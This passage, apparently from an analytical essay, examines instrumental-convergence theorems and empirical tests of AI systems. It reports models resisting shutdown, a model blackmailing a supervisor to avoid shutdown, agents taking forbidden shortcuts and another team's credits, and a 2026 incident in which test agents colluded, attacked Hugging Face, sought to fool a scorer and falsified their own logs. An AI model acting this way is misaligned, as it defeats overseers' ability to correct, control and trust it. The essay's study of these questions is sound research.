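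The proof does not depend on what shutdown is like, so it also implies that a robot will tend not to idle forever at one particular spot in the middle of a room. Keeping options open can be harmless or even welcome. Turner and colleagues suggest that an optimal robot would tend not to break a vase, because a broken vase leaves it with fewer options.

Turner and colleagues also acknowledge limits to their theorems. The theorems apply to optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. In some environments, gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. Counting permutations of a reward function treats them all as equally likely, but AI designers try to choose good reward functions. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They write that nobody yet formally understands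 when agents that seek power in the paper's sense would disempower others.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that these results do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would pursue certain means far enough to disempower humanity permanently. His first objection, which he calls premise shifting, is that the theorems support a different claim from the one the argument needs. The shutdown result helps to show that an AI already trying to disempower humanity would resist being switched off. That is a useful answer to anyone who thinks people could just turn the AI off, but it assumes the AI has this dangerous goal. The theorems about power do not show that it would, since power here only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent that wants to save the whales would seek it too.

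A defender of the convergence thesis can reply that the off switch matters whatever the AI's goal is. Designers rely on it in case they have made a mistake, and an AI that resists shutdown removes that safeguard even if it does so to save whales. This is a good reason to worry about shutdown avoidance, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the claim Thorstad disputes. An AI could avoid shutdown without taking control of the world, by hiding a copy of itself or persuading its operators to leave it running.

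Thorstad also argues that the threat may not be durable, meaning it might be easy to fix. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two Dreamland states in a single step but can never leave the network. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

Suppose Dreamland has nine states and the room in the small case still has three. There are now 12 outcomes, each equally likely to be the best, and nine of them are in Dreamland. The same counting method that made the agent avoid shutdown therefore makes it prefer Dreamland with probability 9/12, which is again 3/4.

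If the defender accepts this result, developers can easily solve the problem by giving their systems a Dreamland instead of an off switch. The defender could instead say that an intelligent agent would notice that nine ways of counting sheep are much the same and would value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for that answer, but he points out that it gives up the assumption behind the original count. If all nine states always have the same reward, Dreamland counts as one outcome, and the probability that it is best falls from 3/4 to 1/4.

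The figure of 3/4 also requires the room's three outcomes to differ in ways the agent cares about. If they always had the same reward, the room would beat shutdown only half the time.

The best reply is probably that real outcomes do differ in this way. An AI that keeps running could build factories, prove theorems or change a government, and many goals would rank those outcomes differently, while hardly any goal distinguishes one way of counting sheep from another. This is reasonable, but it is a judgement about what goals are like that does not follow from the theorems. It also makes it harder to treat shutdown as a single outcome, because the world carries on after an AI stops. An AI that wants to save the whales would care a great deal about which of many possible futures followed.

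Thorstad's remaining objection, which he calls motivational inertness, is that an agent acts on the values it has, so permutations of those values play no part in its decisions. In the junction example, he imagines an agent that gives shutdown a reward of 3 and every other state a reward of 2 or less, and so chooses shutdown. The agent would go right if the reward for shutdown were swapped with that of a state in the right-hand room, but this does not affect its choice under the rewards it actually has.

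The permutations matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad illustrates why that may be false with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values the outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think a slightly different upbringing would have swapped them. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more permutations that favor crime, but it makes him hardly any more likely to commit a crime. He expects something similar of a superintelligent AI that can learn values reasonably well, though imperfectly.

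### Goals that training does not rule out

This last objection is about training, which the theorems of Turner and colleagues leave out. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to include it. They divide states into those the agent visited during training and those it did not. They then define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions for which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. These goals cannot be distinguished by observing the agent in training.

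Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which developers reward an agent for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" led to the same behavior. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent that enters an unfamiliar state, where it can shut down or do something else. Their argument has four steps:

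1. The rewards of unvisited states have no effect on behavior in training. Exchanging two of these rewards therefore turns one training-compatible goal into another.
2. Suppose shutdown is optimal for some compatible goal. The agent collects the shutdown reward once, but it could collect the reward of a state it can keep returning to again and again. The shutdown reward must therefore be the larger of the two.
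3. Exchange those two rewards. The agent can now collect the larger one repeatedly by staying on, so shutdown is no longer optimal.
4. If there are *n* states that the agent can keep returning to, there are *n* different exchanges. Each goal that favors shutdown then has *n* counterparts that favor avoiding it.

At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that favor one side or the other therefore favor avoiding shutdown. The fraction is 3/4 with three such states and 9/10 with nine.

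The last step uses a theorem from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), which extends the earlier work beyond optimal agents. A decision procedure is retargetable if permuting its rewards, or whatever else sets its target, can switch its choice from one group of actions to another. Turner and Tadepalli show that retargetability is enough to produce power-seeking tendencies, and that many procedures are retargetable, including some that are far from optimal.

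The agent must be patient enough for repeated rewards to matter. In the calculation, the discounted number of visits to a state must be more than 1. If the agent needs ten steps to reach a state and then stays there, that number is γ⁹/(1 − γ), which is about 3.9 when γ is 0.9 but only about 0.004 when γ is 0.5.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal, that every training-compatible goal is equally likely, and that there are finitely many states and actions. They further assume that no reward is negative and that the agent cannot return from the new state to any state it saw in training. Some of these assumptions favor the conclusion. If rewards could be negative, for example, an agent that expected only negative rewards from staying on might prefer to shut down. The agent also receives the reward for shutdown only once in this model, whereas in the junction example of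 Turner and colleagues it keeps receiving that reward forever.

The result partly answers Thorstad. Even if designers choose good rewards and see good behavior throughout training, the system may still have a goal that leads it to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But he can question the assumption that all goals compatible with training are equally likely. Even in CoinRun, the agent followed a simple rule that had worked before, rather than acting as though unfamiliar positions had random rewards. If an AI had accepted shutdown in thousands of varied training situations, the simplest rule it could have learned might be to accept shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar show that many goals are compatible with good behavior in training, but not which of them training tends to produce.

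### Taking resources from a region

In an earlier model, published in 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares study what an agent would do to a part of the world it doesn't care about, rather than counting goals. They divide the universe into a finite number of regions. At each step, the agent shares its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and some of these actions produce new resources. A region's next state depends only on its current state and what the agent does there. The agent adds up its utility across all regions and a finite number of steps, without discounting. Thorstad (2024) describes the model in detail in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*.

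A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that always returns at least the resources the agent puts in and sometimes returns more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three things about cheap lunches that the agent can combine with an otherwise optimal plan:

- If the agent is indifferent to a region, adding a cheap lunch there is also optimal.
- If it is indifferent to the region and the extra resources would bring more utility elsewhere, every optimal plan extracts resources from the region.
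- If it does care about the region, but its possible loss there is at most *c*, every optimal plan still extracts resources as long as the cheap lunch would gain it more than *c* elsewhere.

They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. An unspent bit has the value 1 and a spent bit 0. The agent can destroy an unspent bit to get one unit of energy, and it can use one unit of energy to restore a spent bit. It wants as many unspent bits as possible but gives some regions more weight than others. Suppose people live in a region with a weight of 1 and another region has a weight of 2. Destroying a bit in the human region to restore one in the other turns 1 unit of utility into 2, so the agent continues until it runs out of bits to destroy or restore. If the human region has the greater weight, the agent instead destroys bits in the other region to restore spent bits where people live.

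Thorstad finds the results for indifferent agents plausible but unsurprising. As an example, he writes that he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. He also points out that the designers presumably set the weights, and that the model gives no reason to expect them to give the human region a low weight. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply in effect that a high weight would not be enough, because the agent would rearrange the human region to suit its own preferences, which are unlikely to match people's complicated preferences. Their reply may well be right, but Thorstad is correct that it does not follow from the theorems.

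The model is most useful as a challenge to anyone who expects an indifferent superintelligence to leave people alone. They need to explain why it would lose more than it gained by taking people's resources. The obvious explanation is that people would resist, but the model leaves out one important kind of resistance. In the model, events in one region cannot affect another, so people cannot respond to an attack on their region by striking the agent somewhere else.

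Thorstad suggests simple ways to make an agent less willing to sacrifice the human region. The agent could multiply the utility of each act by the probability that people would judge the act not to be catastrophic, or ignore acts for which that probability is too low. Multiplying would not always work, because a large enough utility can outweigh a low probability. If an act had a 10 percent chance of being judged not catastrophic, it would lose to a safe act worth 150 if its utility were 1,000, but win if its utility were 10,000. Ignoring acts below a threshold avoids this problem, provided the agent estimates the probabilities honestly and accurately.

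### Random desires

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests Bostrom's thesis by assuming we know nothing about what a superintelligent agent wants. He calls the agent Sia and represents her desires as a function that assigns a number to each world, meaning each way things might turn out. He supposes that her desires are a random sample from all such functions, on three conditions. First, we expect every world to satisfy her desires equally well. Second, how much she likes a world is as likely to exceed our expectation by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount. Third, learning how much she likes some worlds gives us no information about how much she likes the others.

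Gallow counts an action as convergent if Sia is more likely to choose it than she would be if she picked among her options at random. This is a low bar, since with ten options an action would pass if its probability were 11 percent. He finds three biases:

- Sia tends to choose actions that leave less to chance.
- She tends to preserve her desires, as Bostrom expected.
- She tends to choose actions that give her more choices later.

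Gallow finds no bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or acquiring resources. The draft he posted for comment lists the same three biases and the same negative findings as the published paper.

In a single decision between two actions with different expected consequences, each action is equally likely to be the better one. In the room example, entering is better than shutdown with probability 3/4 only because Sia can choose among the three outcomes once she is inside. If chance decided the outcome, the probability would be 1/2. This advantage from having a later choice is Gallow's third bias.

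The bias against uncertain actions appears only when there are three or more actions. The expected utility of an uncertain action averages Sia's desires over many worlds, and an average of random numbers is seldom extreme. The best of several options usually has an extreme value, so an uncertain action is less likely to be the best. Gallow proves this for normally distributed desires. For example, suppose two actions each lead to one certain world and a third is equally likely to lead to any of four other worlds. Each certain action is best with a probability of about 36 percent, and the uncertain one with a probability of about 28 percent.

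This bias might even work against self-improvement. Gallow points out that Sia may not know what she would choose once she was more intelligent, so enhancing her mind seems to leave more to chance. Her survival might also leave more to chance if she is a very new and disruptive presence in the world.

Preserving her desires usually helps Sia because a later self who wants the same things will tend to make the choices she wants now. Gallow imagines an exception in which an agent wants to press a particular button as many times as possible, but each press changes what the agent wants, so it has to give up its present desire in order to act on it.

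Gallow says that a bias towards more choices is not the same as a bias towards survival or resources, though they may coincide in particular decisions. A bias towards more choices would often favour avoiding shutdown, because an agent that is off usually has no more choices to make. His results are therefore weaker evidence against shutdown avoidance than his list of negative findings suggests. The bias is less closely tied to keeping resources, since Sia might have to spend them to gain more choices.

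Gallow's negative result about resources depends heavily on how he samples desires. Most human projects have some structure. For example, someone who prefers a world with a million paperclips to one with a thousand will probably like two million even more, and extra steel would help make them. Under Gallow's conditions, Sia's ranking of the first two worlds is no evidence of how Sia ranks the third. Hardly any of the desires he samples would amount to wanting more of something, so it isn't surprising that resources don't help with most of them.

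A defender of Bostrom can therefore say that developers will not give their systems desires like these. Gallow grants random sampling only for the sake of argument, and he accepts as fair the objection that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary. But a defender who relies on what real goals are like is no longer arguing from ignorance about what the AI wants. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* points out that a result that needs substantial assumptions about goals or the environment gives only limited support to Bostrom's thesis. We could still learn a lot from such a result about a particular AI system if we had evidence that the system's goals were of the kind the result assumes.

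## Whether current AI systems pursue convergent goals

Goal Pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents would in fact pursue the means that help them. Because this claim is about behavior, researchers can test it on existing systems. They have mostly tested large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and then from further training on tasks. Many of these models now work as agents that run commands, read files and send messages on a computer, often without a person checking each step.

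One case of an AI system resisting shutdown would not show much. Good evidence for Goal Pursuit would have four features:

- The behavior serves some other goal, such as finishing a task.
- It appears across different kinds of task.
- Nobody asked for it or hinted at it.
- It disappears when it stops being useful.

If a model stops avoiding shutdown when doing so no longer helps it achieve its goal, that is especially strong evidence that the behavior was instrumental. A model that avoided shutdown because it was trained on many stories about rebellious computers, or because its training happened to reward something similar, would probably keep doing so. An experimenter can check this by running two versions of a task that differ only in whether avoiding shutdown is useful.

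### Shutdown tests

The best-known tests of self-preservation come from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, treats their study as the most comprehensive of its kind. The researchers asked thirteen models to solve math problems, and a model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned the model that running the command again would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted it as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems.

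The three most capable models, all from 2025, were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. They resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 percent for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 percent when the researchers told it to comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2 percent only when they gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

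Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied to an early round of these results in July 2025. They argued that the models might be confused about what people wanted, because the models had instructions to finish the problems and a warning about shutdown, but no clear statement of which took priority. They told three leading models exactly how to allow the shutdown, which was to ask for the next problem as usual. According to Thorstad, this eliminated the resistance completely. The reply came out a month before GPT-5, so it could not have covered that model.

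Rajamanoharan and Nanda also tried explaining that the operators were shutting the model down to wipe it and replace it with a more capable one. This eliminated the resistance too. If the models had cared about their own survival, the explanation should have made them resist more.

But a model given ambiguous instructions may still resist shutdown for an instrumental reason. A model that gets around a shutdown script to finish its math problems behaves much like Omohundro's chess robot. The tests suggest that a clear request to shut down easily overrode this reason in most models by changing their goal. A useful further test would schedule the shutdown for after the last problem. A model whose only goal was to finish the problems would then have no reason to resist.

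Thorstad accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations unless developers intervene. He thinks the evidence falls well short of showing that they would resist when their actions were leading to an existential catastrophe. The study used one task, in which continuing to run did no significant harm, and most of the resistance that continued despite clear instructions came from Grok 4. These are good reasons not to generalize from the study to catastrophes, but they are less reassuring about ordinary use, because three of the thirteen models resisted nearly every time when they had no instruction about shutdown.

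### The blackmail experiment

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study, gave the company's model Claude 4 access to fictional emails. The model could infer from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

Nobody asked the model to blackmail anyone, and the threat served an obvious purpose. But the scenario gave the model a secret, a deadline and a victim, as a thriller would. A model that has learned to continue stories might write the threat because it is the obvious next scene. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) notes that models in this series of experiments also leaked information, and that their behavior changed with cues about whether the situation was a test. This makes it hard to estimate how often a similar model would blackmail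 someone in a real office.

Some harmful acts by agents in fictional companies do not point to self-preservation. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) examines scenarios in which the company's interests conflict with the law, and reports agents covering up fraud and violent crime for their employer. These agents may just be playing the role of a loyal employee, and the same tendency to play a role could contribute to the blackmail.

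### InstrumentalEval and the effect of training

If instrumental behavior comes from pursuing goals, training that rewards success might make it more common. He et al. (2025) created a set of tests called InstrumentalEval to investigate whether this happens in language models. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, October 2026) used these tests to follow a single model through its training.

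InstrumentalEval has 76 tasks in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, making copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behavior, pretending to be aligned, and deception. The model being tested writes a response to each task, and a second AI model scores the response from 0 to 1 for instrumental reasoning. A score of at least 0.5 counts as a positive case. The model doesn't have to carry anything out, so the test measures what it writes about a situation.

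Alparslan and colleagues chose OLMo-3-7B-Think, a fairly small model whose developers have released versions from many points in its training. The developers first trained it to imitate good answers, then to prefer better answers to worse ones. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers in subjects such as math and coding and rewards the correct ones.

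The share of positive cases was 25.0 percent after the imitation stage and 38.2 percent after the preference stage. It reached 46.1 percent at step 200 of reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8 percent by the end. In a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the model, the share fell from 35.5 percent after imitation to 22.4 percent at the end.

These results are evidence against the prediction that more training for reward always produces more instrumental behavior. They are weaker evidence about training in general, because surviving or acquiring resources would not have helped the model solve a short math problem. Training an agent for days on projects that others might interrupt could have a different effect.

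The size of the rise and fall is also uncertain. The average score fell by much less than the share of positive cases, from 0.303 after imitation to 0.224 at the end of training. Alparslan and colleagues also had a second AI judge score the same responses, and at step 200 the two judges agreed on only 55 percent of the tasks. A second judge labeling at random would have agreed with the first on between 46 and 54 percent, whatever share it marked positive. Agreement at the end of training was 88 percent, but by then the main judge marked only nine of 76 cases positive, so a second judge that marked none positive would also have agreed with it 88 percent of the time.

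The wording of the prompts is another problem. Alparslan and colleagues classified 41 of the 76 prompts as overtly harmful in tone, so many responses might be reactions to the hint in that tone. They found that tone and two other features of the wording explained about 15 percent of the variation in scores, and that statistically correcting for harmful tone did not change the overall fall. Tone alone therefore probably does not explain the trend, but the percentages are a poor guide to how the model would behave without such prompts.

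### Shortcuts at work

*Instrumental Choices*, from May 2026, comes closest to testing all four features. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues built seven realistic tasks in which an agent works at a computer with company files, policies and tools. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut, which company policy usually forbids. For example, an agent that must keep a cloud service within its budget can ask for more money or take credits from another team without approval. An agent that must finish some analyses before its virtual machine shuts down can request an extension or interfere with the shutdown controls.

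The researchers ran ten models three times on each of eight versions of every task, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 percent. The counts below are out of 210 runs per version, and some are calculated from the percentage-point differences in the paper.

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---:|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
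| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, but the policy is vague | 14 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

The two versions that permitted the shortcut give the clearest evidence that usefulness matters. Agents took it 17 times when it helped and once when it did not. Because these agents had permission, the best evidence of disobedience is instead the rise from 4 to 37 uses of the forbidden shortcut when the official procedure stopped working and the shortcut became the only way to finish.

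Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also examined what the agents did before taking a shortcut. In 83 of the 86 cases, the agent appeared from the record to be trying to complete its task. In 74 of those 83, it had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or another document that set out the limits. Ignorance of the rules therefore does not explain most of the cases.

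Critical stakes made no difference, which is a little surprising. If an agent weighs the value of success against the downside of breaking a rule, making success more valuable should sometimes lead it to break the rule. There were too few cases to rule out a modest effect, but there is no sign that the agents were making this calculation.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3 percent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 percent. The other eight models together took it in 2.2 percent, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never did. When the official way to cover a budget shortfall failed, for instance, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Three of the seven tasks, including the one with the virtual machine, accounted for 73 of the 86 shortcuts.

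Small changes to the instructions also had a large effect on the Gemini models. In a follow-up where the official procedure was blocked, they took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report the block reduced this to 4 of 18.

The study supports a modest version of Goal Pursuit, in which some current models sometimes break a rule because doing so helps them finish a task. It doesn't show convergence across final goals, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge. Moving credits and keeping a machine running are different means for different tasks, but the agents may have had the same final goal throughout, to complete whatever they had been told to do. A test of Bostrom's full thesis would need agents with different final goals.

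### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main independent source on their motives is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on August 26 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning.

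The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to use one particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve data, called a flag, as proof of success. The test's creators estimate that between 30 and 40 percent of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to join the attack. Around 95 percent of those involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

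The agents mainly wanted to learn how their work would be scored, rather than to find the answers. Within hours of starting to communicate, they had worked out how to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and fail them for getting the flags in the wrong way, so they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked and how to fool it. In fact, OpenAI did not use a scorer that read the records, and the agents could have achieved a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

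METR used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack at its busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons. Ninety-seven cited information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 cited solutions or records of earlier attempts. Sixty-six cited a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 cited helping other agents. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely. It also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

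Besides information, the agents gained wider access to the internet, the use of another organization's rented computing space, and entry to some of Hugging Face's private databases and code. They also obtained administrator credentials for one of OpenAI's internal systems and learned to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small tests of this falsification in about 7 percent of the records. None of these things was part of the task, and most would have been useful for many other tasks, as the convergence thesis predicts for resource acquisition.

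The agents' behavior fits the thesis less well on self-preservation. They often ran experiments that could end their own runs, to learn something that would help the others. One still had a very large budget left when other agents urged it to give up its run. It reasoned that its own prospects were already close to zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." This could fit Bostrom's view that a software agent may care little about any one copy of itself, but only if the copies share a goal. Many of these agents had different tasks, and helping another agent did not raise their own scores.

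### Convergence or a habit of chasing scores

In September 2026, Hindustan Times reported one explanation from Helen Toner of Georgetown University. Reinforcement learning often rewards a model for reaching the right result, however it got there, so a model that finds a way to cheat on a training task receives the same reward as one that solves it. Developers also train models to be persistent. Toner said that if you give a very persistent system something it cannot do, "it will look for ways to cheat."

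On this account the agents at Hugging Face were following a habit. METR's report lends this some support, as it mentions that agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May 2026. If that had helped them earn rewards, training would have reinforced it. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. That training might explain why the agents helped each other to their own disadvantage, which neither self-preservation nor the pursuit of their own scores explains well.

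But habit alone does not explain how the agents chose their means. One planned to tamper with the scoring of its own run, but dropped the plan after estimating that tampering would help in less than 5 percent of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20 percent. Another had coordinated hundreds of agents and hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test. It seemed to lose interest in the attack when the agents it had assigned found no connection, though METR cautions that the record ends soon afterwards and the agent may simply have run out of budget. Both cases look like instrumental reasoning, in which an agent gives up a means once it no longer seems worth pursuing.

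The two explanations are compatible. Training may have taught the agents to pursue a passing score and keep trying, while the agents may have inferred on their own that access and information would help. A reader commenting on an article about the incident suggested, as a simpler alternative to "rogue agency", that the agents were trying very hard to complete their task and that communicating and hiding information became useful ways to do it. That is also a fair description of instrumental convergence on a small scale.

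Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, took a much more alarming view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She wrote that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots, reached a similar view in a series of lectures. According to a summary by the podcast 80,000 Hours, he argued that the incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. He said it differed mainly in that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome or aim to take over completely.

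The evidence supports Christiano's view of what was missing. METR found that the agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. The agents also showed little respect for human authority. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

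MIT economist and 2024 Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu gives a different interpretation in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, October 2026). He sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if developers train and monitor them better. He argues that developers teach models to cheat by optimizing them for narrow measures such as test scores and task completion. He compares the result to a car with an impressive engine whose steering and brakes don't work. He recommends using simpler measures and building systems for specific kinds of work, with the measures carefully adjusted to each.

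Acemoglu and Christiano partly agree on the cause. Christiano also thinks that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. They differ mainly on what happens as models become more capable. Acemoglu expects more malfunctions, while Christiano worries that a system will pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

The incident gives some support to Acemoglu's diagnosis but less to the idea that specialized systems would be safer. The agents already had a narrow task, and wider access was still useful for it. An agent that did only hacking tests would have had the same reason to seek that access. Better measures of success are more promising. If the test had given credit for showing that a task was impossible, many of the agents would have had much less reason to cheat. The follow-up with the Gemini models also supports this, since an approved way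 to report a blocked procedure cut shortcuts by more than two thirds.

Records of the incident alone are not enough to determine how much of the behavior came from habit, and METR's investigation did not cover how training had produced the behavior. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants future investigators to answer, including whether misbehavior can be traced to particular training runs that reinforced it and whether it emerged suddenly. Researchers could also give the same models an impossible task in which wider access was plainly useless. If the agents still sought it, they would be acting from habit.

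### Do AI systems try to improve themselves?

Greater intelligence is the convergent goal that matters most for an intelligence explosion, but InstrumentalEval has no category for self-improvement, and none of the tasks in *Instrumental Choices* tests it. The closest is a customer support task in which an agent can leave hidden notes for its later sessions. The notes might help it perform better in those sessions, but they would not make it more intelligent.

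Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to make the group more capable. They built shared tools, found better ways to communicate and looked for abilities that might be useful to everyone. In Bostrom's terms, this is closer to improving technology and acquiring resources than to cognitive enhancement. METR's report describes agents gaining tools and access, but it doesn't describe any trying to retrain themselves or build a more capable successor.

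AI systems also do a growing share of AI research, but they do it because companies assign it to them. This is evidence of what they can do, but it doesn't establish whether they would try to improve themselves if nobody asked.

A direct test could give an agent a task unrelated to self-improvement, such as analyzing sales figures. The agent would also be able to make itself more capable, for example by increasing its memory or training an improved copy of itself, but the instructions would not mention this. The task would have two versions, one hard enough for extra ability to help and one so easy that it would make no difference. If agents with different goals improved themselves in the hard version but not in the easy one, that would be good evidence that they pursue self-improvement as a means to their other goals.

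## Self-improvement as a means to almost any goal

Tests of current AI systems leave open whether those systems would try to improve themselves if nobody asked them to. The main reason to expect this of more capable systems is an argument in four steps:

1. A more intelligent agent makes better decisions.
2. Better decisions raise the chance of success for almost any final goal.
3. An agent that can make itself more intelligent therefore has a reason to do so.
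4. The improved agent has the same final goal and can improve itself further, so it has the same reason again.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon gave a short version of this argument in 2012, quoted in *When Machines Improve Machines*. They wrote that once programmers build an AI that is better than people at designing AI, its instrumental goal of self-improvement "may motivate a positive feedback loop of self-enhancement". This adds a motive to Good's argument, and each new version of the AI must keep that motive for the improvements to continue.

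### Improvements that last

Omohundro (2008) bases his version of the argument on how long an improvement lasts. Most actions help an agent once, but a better algorithm can help with everything the agent does afterwards, so even a small gain may be worth a lot of effort.

How much effort depends on how much time the agent has left. Suppose it has *N* hours to work on its goal and can spend *h* of them on a change that raises its hourly output by a fraction *g*. The change pays off if

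(*N* − *h*) × (1 + *g*) > *N*

An agent with 1,000 hours left benefits from spending ten of them learning to work 5 percent faster, because it can then do almost 1,040 hours' worth of work at its old speed in the remaining 990. With only 100 hours left, it would lose by doing so, since it would get just 94.5 hours' worth of work done in the remaining 90. Gallow gives a more extreme example, an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to improve itself would only delay the milk.

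In a 2007 talk, Omohundro described a self-improving system as one with detailed models of its own program, its hardware and the logic it reasons with. It could use these models to think through a change before making it. Because a harmful change can last as long as a helpful one, he expected AI systems to study themselves closely and to be careful about what they changed.

Omohundro also thought it hopeless to try to stop capable systems from improving themselves. If designers cut a system off from its own machine code, he expected it to treat the barrier as another problem to solve. He compared this with the human self-improvement industry, which he estimated at $8 billion. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because most people who buy self-improvement books and courses spend a modest amount and then go back to what they were doing.

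### The value of information

Bostrom expects many types of intelligent agent to seek cognitive enhancement, because improvements in rationality and intelligence tend to improve an agent's decisions and so make it more likely to achieve its final goals. For similar reasons, he expects agents to value many kinds of information, and a standard result in decision theory supports this.

The value of a piece of information is the expected utility of the best decision with it, minus the expected utility of the best decision without it. If *x* is what the agent might learn and *a* is an action, then

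Value of information = E[max EU(*a* | *x*)] − max EU(*a*)

where "max" picks the best action and E is the average over everything the agent might learn.

For example, suppose an AI that wants paperclips has to choose between two machines. The old one will make 60. The new one will make 100 if it works and none if it doesn't, and the AI thinks the chances are even. With no more information, it should use the old machine, because the new one makes only 50 on average. If it could test the new machine first, it would make 100 paperclips half the time and 60 the other half, which averages 80, or 20 more than it would make without the test.

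The value is never negative because the agent can ignore what it learns. Here, the AI can still use the old machine whatever the test shows. But the value can be zero. If the old machine made 110 paperclips, no test result would change the AI's choice.

Bostrom notes that this model depends on assumptions that often fail in the real world, namely that knowledge is only a means and that other agents can't see into the agent's mind. Someone who witnesses a crime, for instance, may be in danger because the criminal can tell what she knows. The formula also leaves out the resources used to get the information. If the test used up enough wire for 25 paperclips, the AI should skip it.

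The result also covers less than the argument for self-improvement needs. It concerns an agent that already makes the best use of what it knows and then learns more, whereas a more intelligent agent reasons better from the same information. Better reasoning should usually help, since the agent could still choose whatever it would have chosen before. But an agent can ignore a useless fact more easily than it can undo a change that has damaged its judgement or altered its goals.

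### When more intelligence is not worth the cost

Some improvements in rationality would make hardly any difference. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60 percent chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60 percent chance of no rain. A bookmaker could sell it two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if it rains and the other paying a dollar if it doesn't. The agent would lose 20 cents whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Bostrom argues that an agent that never bets, or doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, loses little by leaving its beliefs as they are and saves the effort of correcting them.

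Omohundro expects AI systems to go further. He argues that evolution and markets remove only the kinds of irrationality that competitors currently exploit, while a self-improving AI would consider every weakness that anyone might exploit in the future and would have an incentive to remove them all, if this didn't take too many resources. He and Bostrom therefore disagree mostly about how many resources it would take. Making a very large set of beliefs fully consistent could take an enormous amount of computing, so Bostrom's more modest expectation seems more likely to be right.

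Reliable advice can also substitute for an agent's own intelligence. Most people with a strange rash see a doctor instead of studying medicine themselves. Similarly, an AI that runs a warehouse could send its hardest questions to a more capable system without changing its own program.

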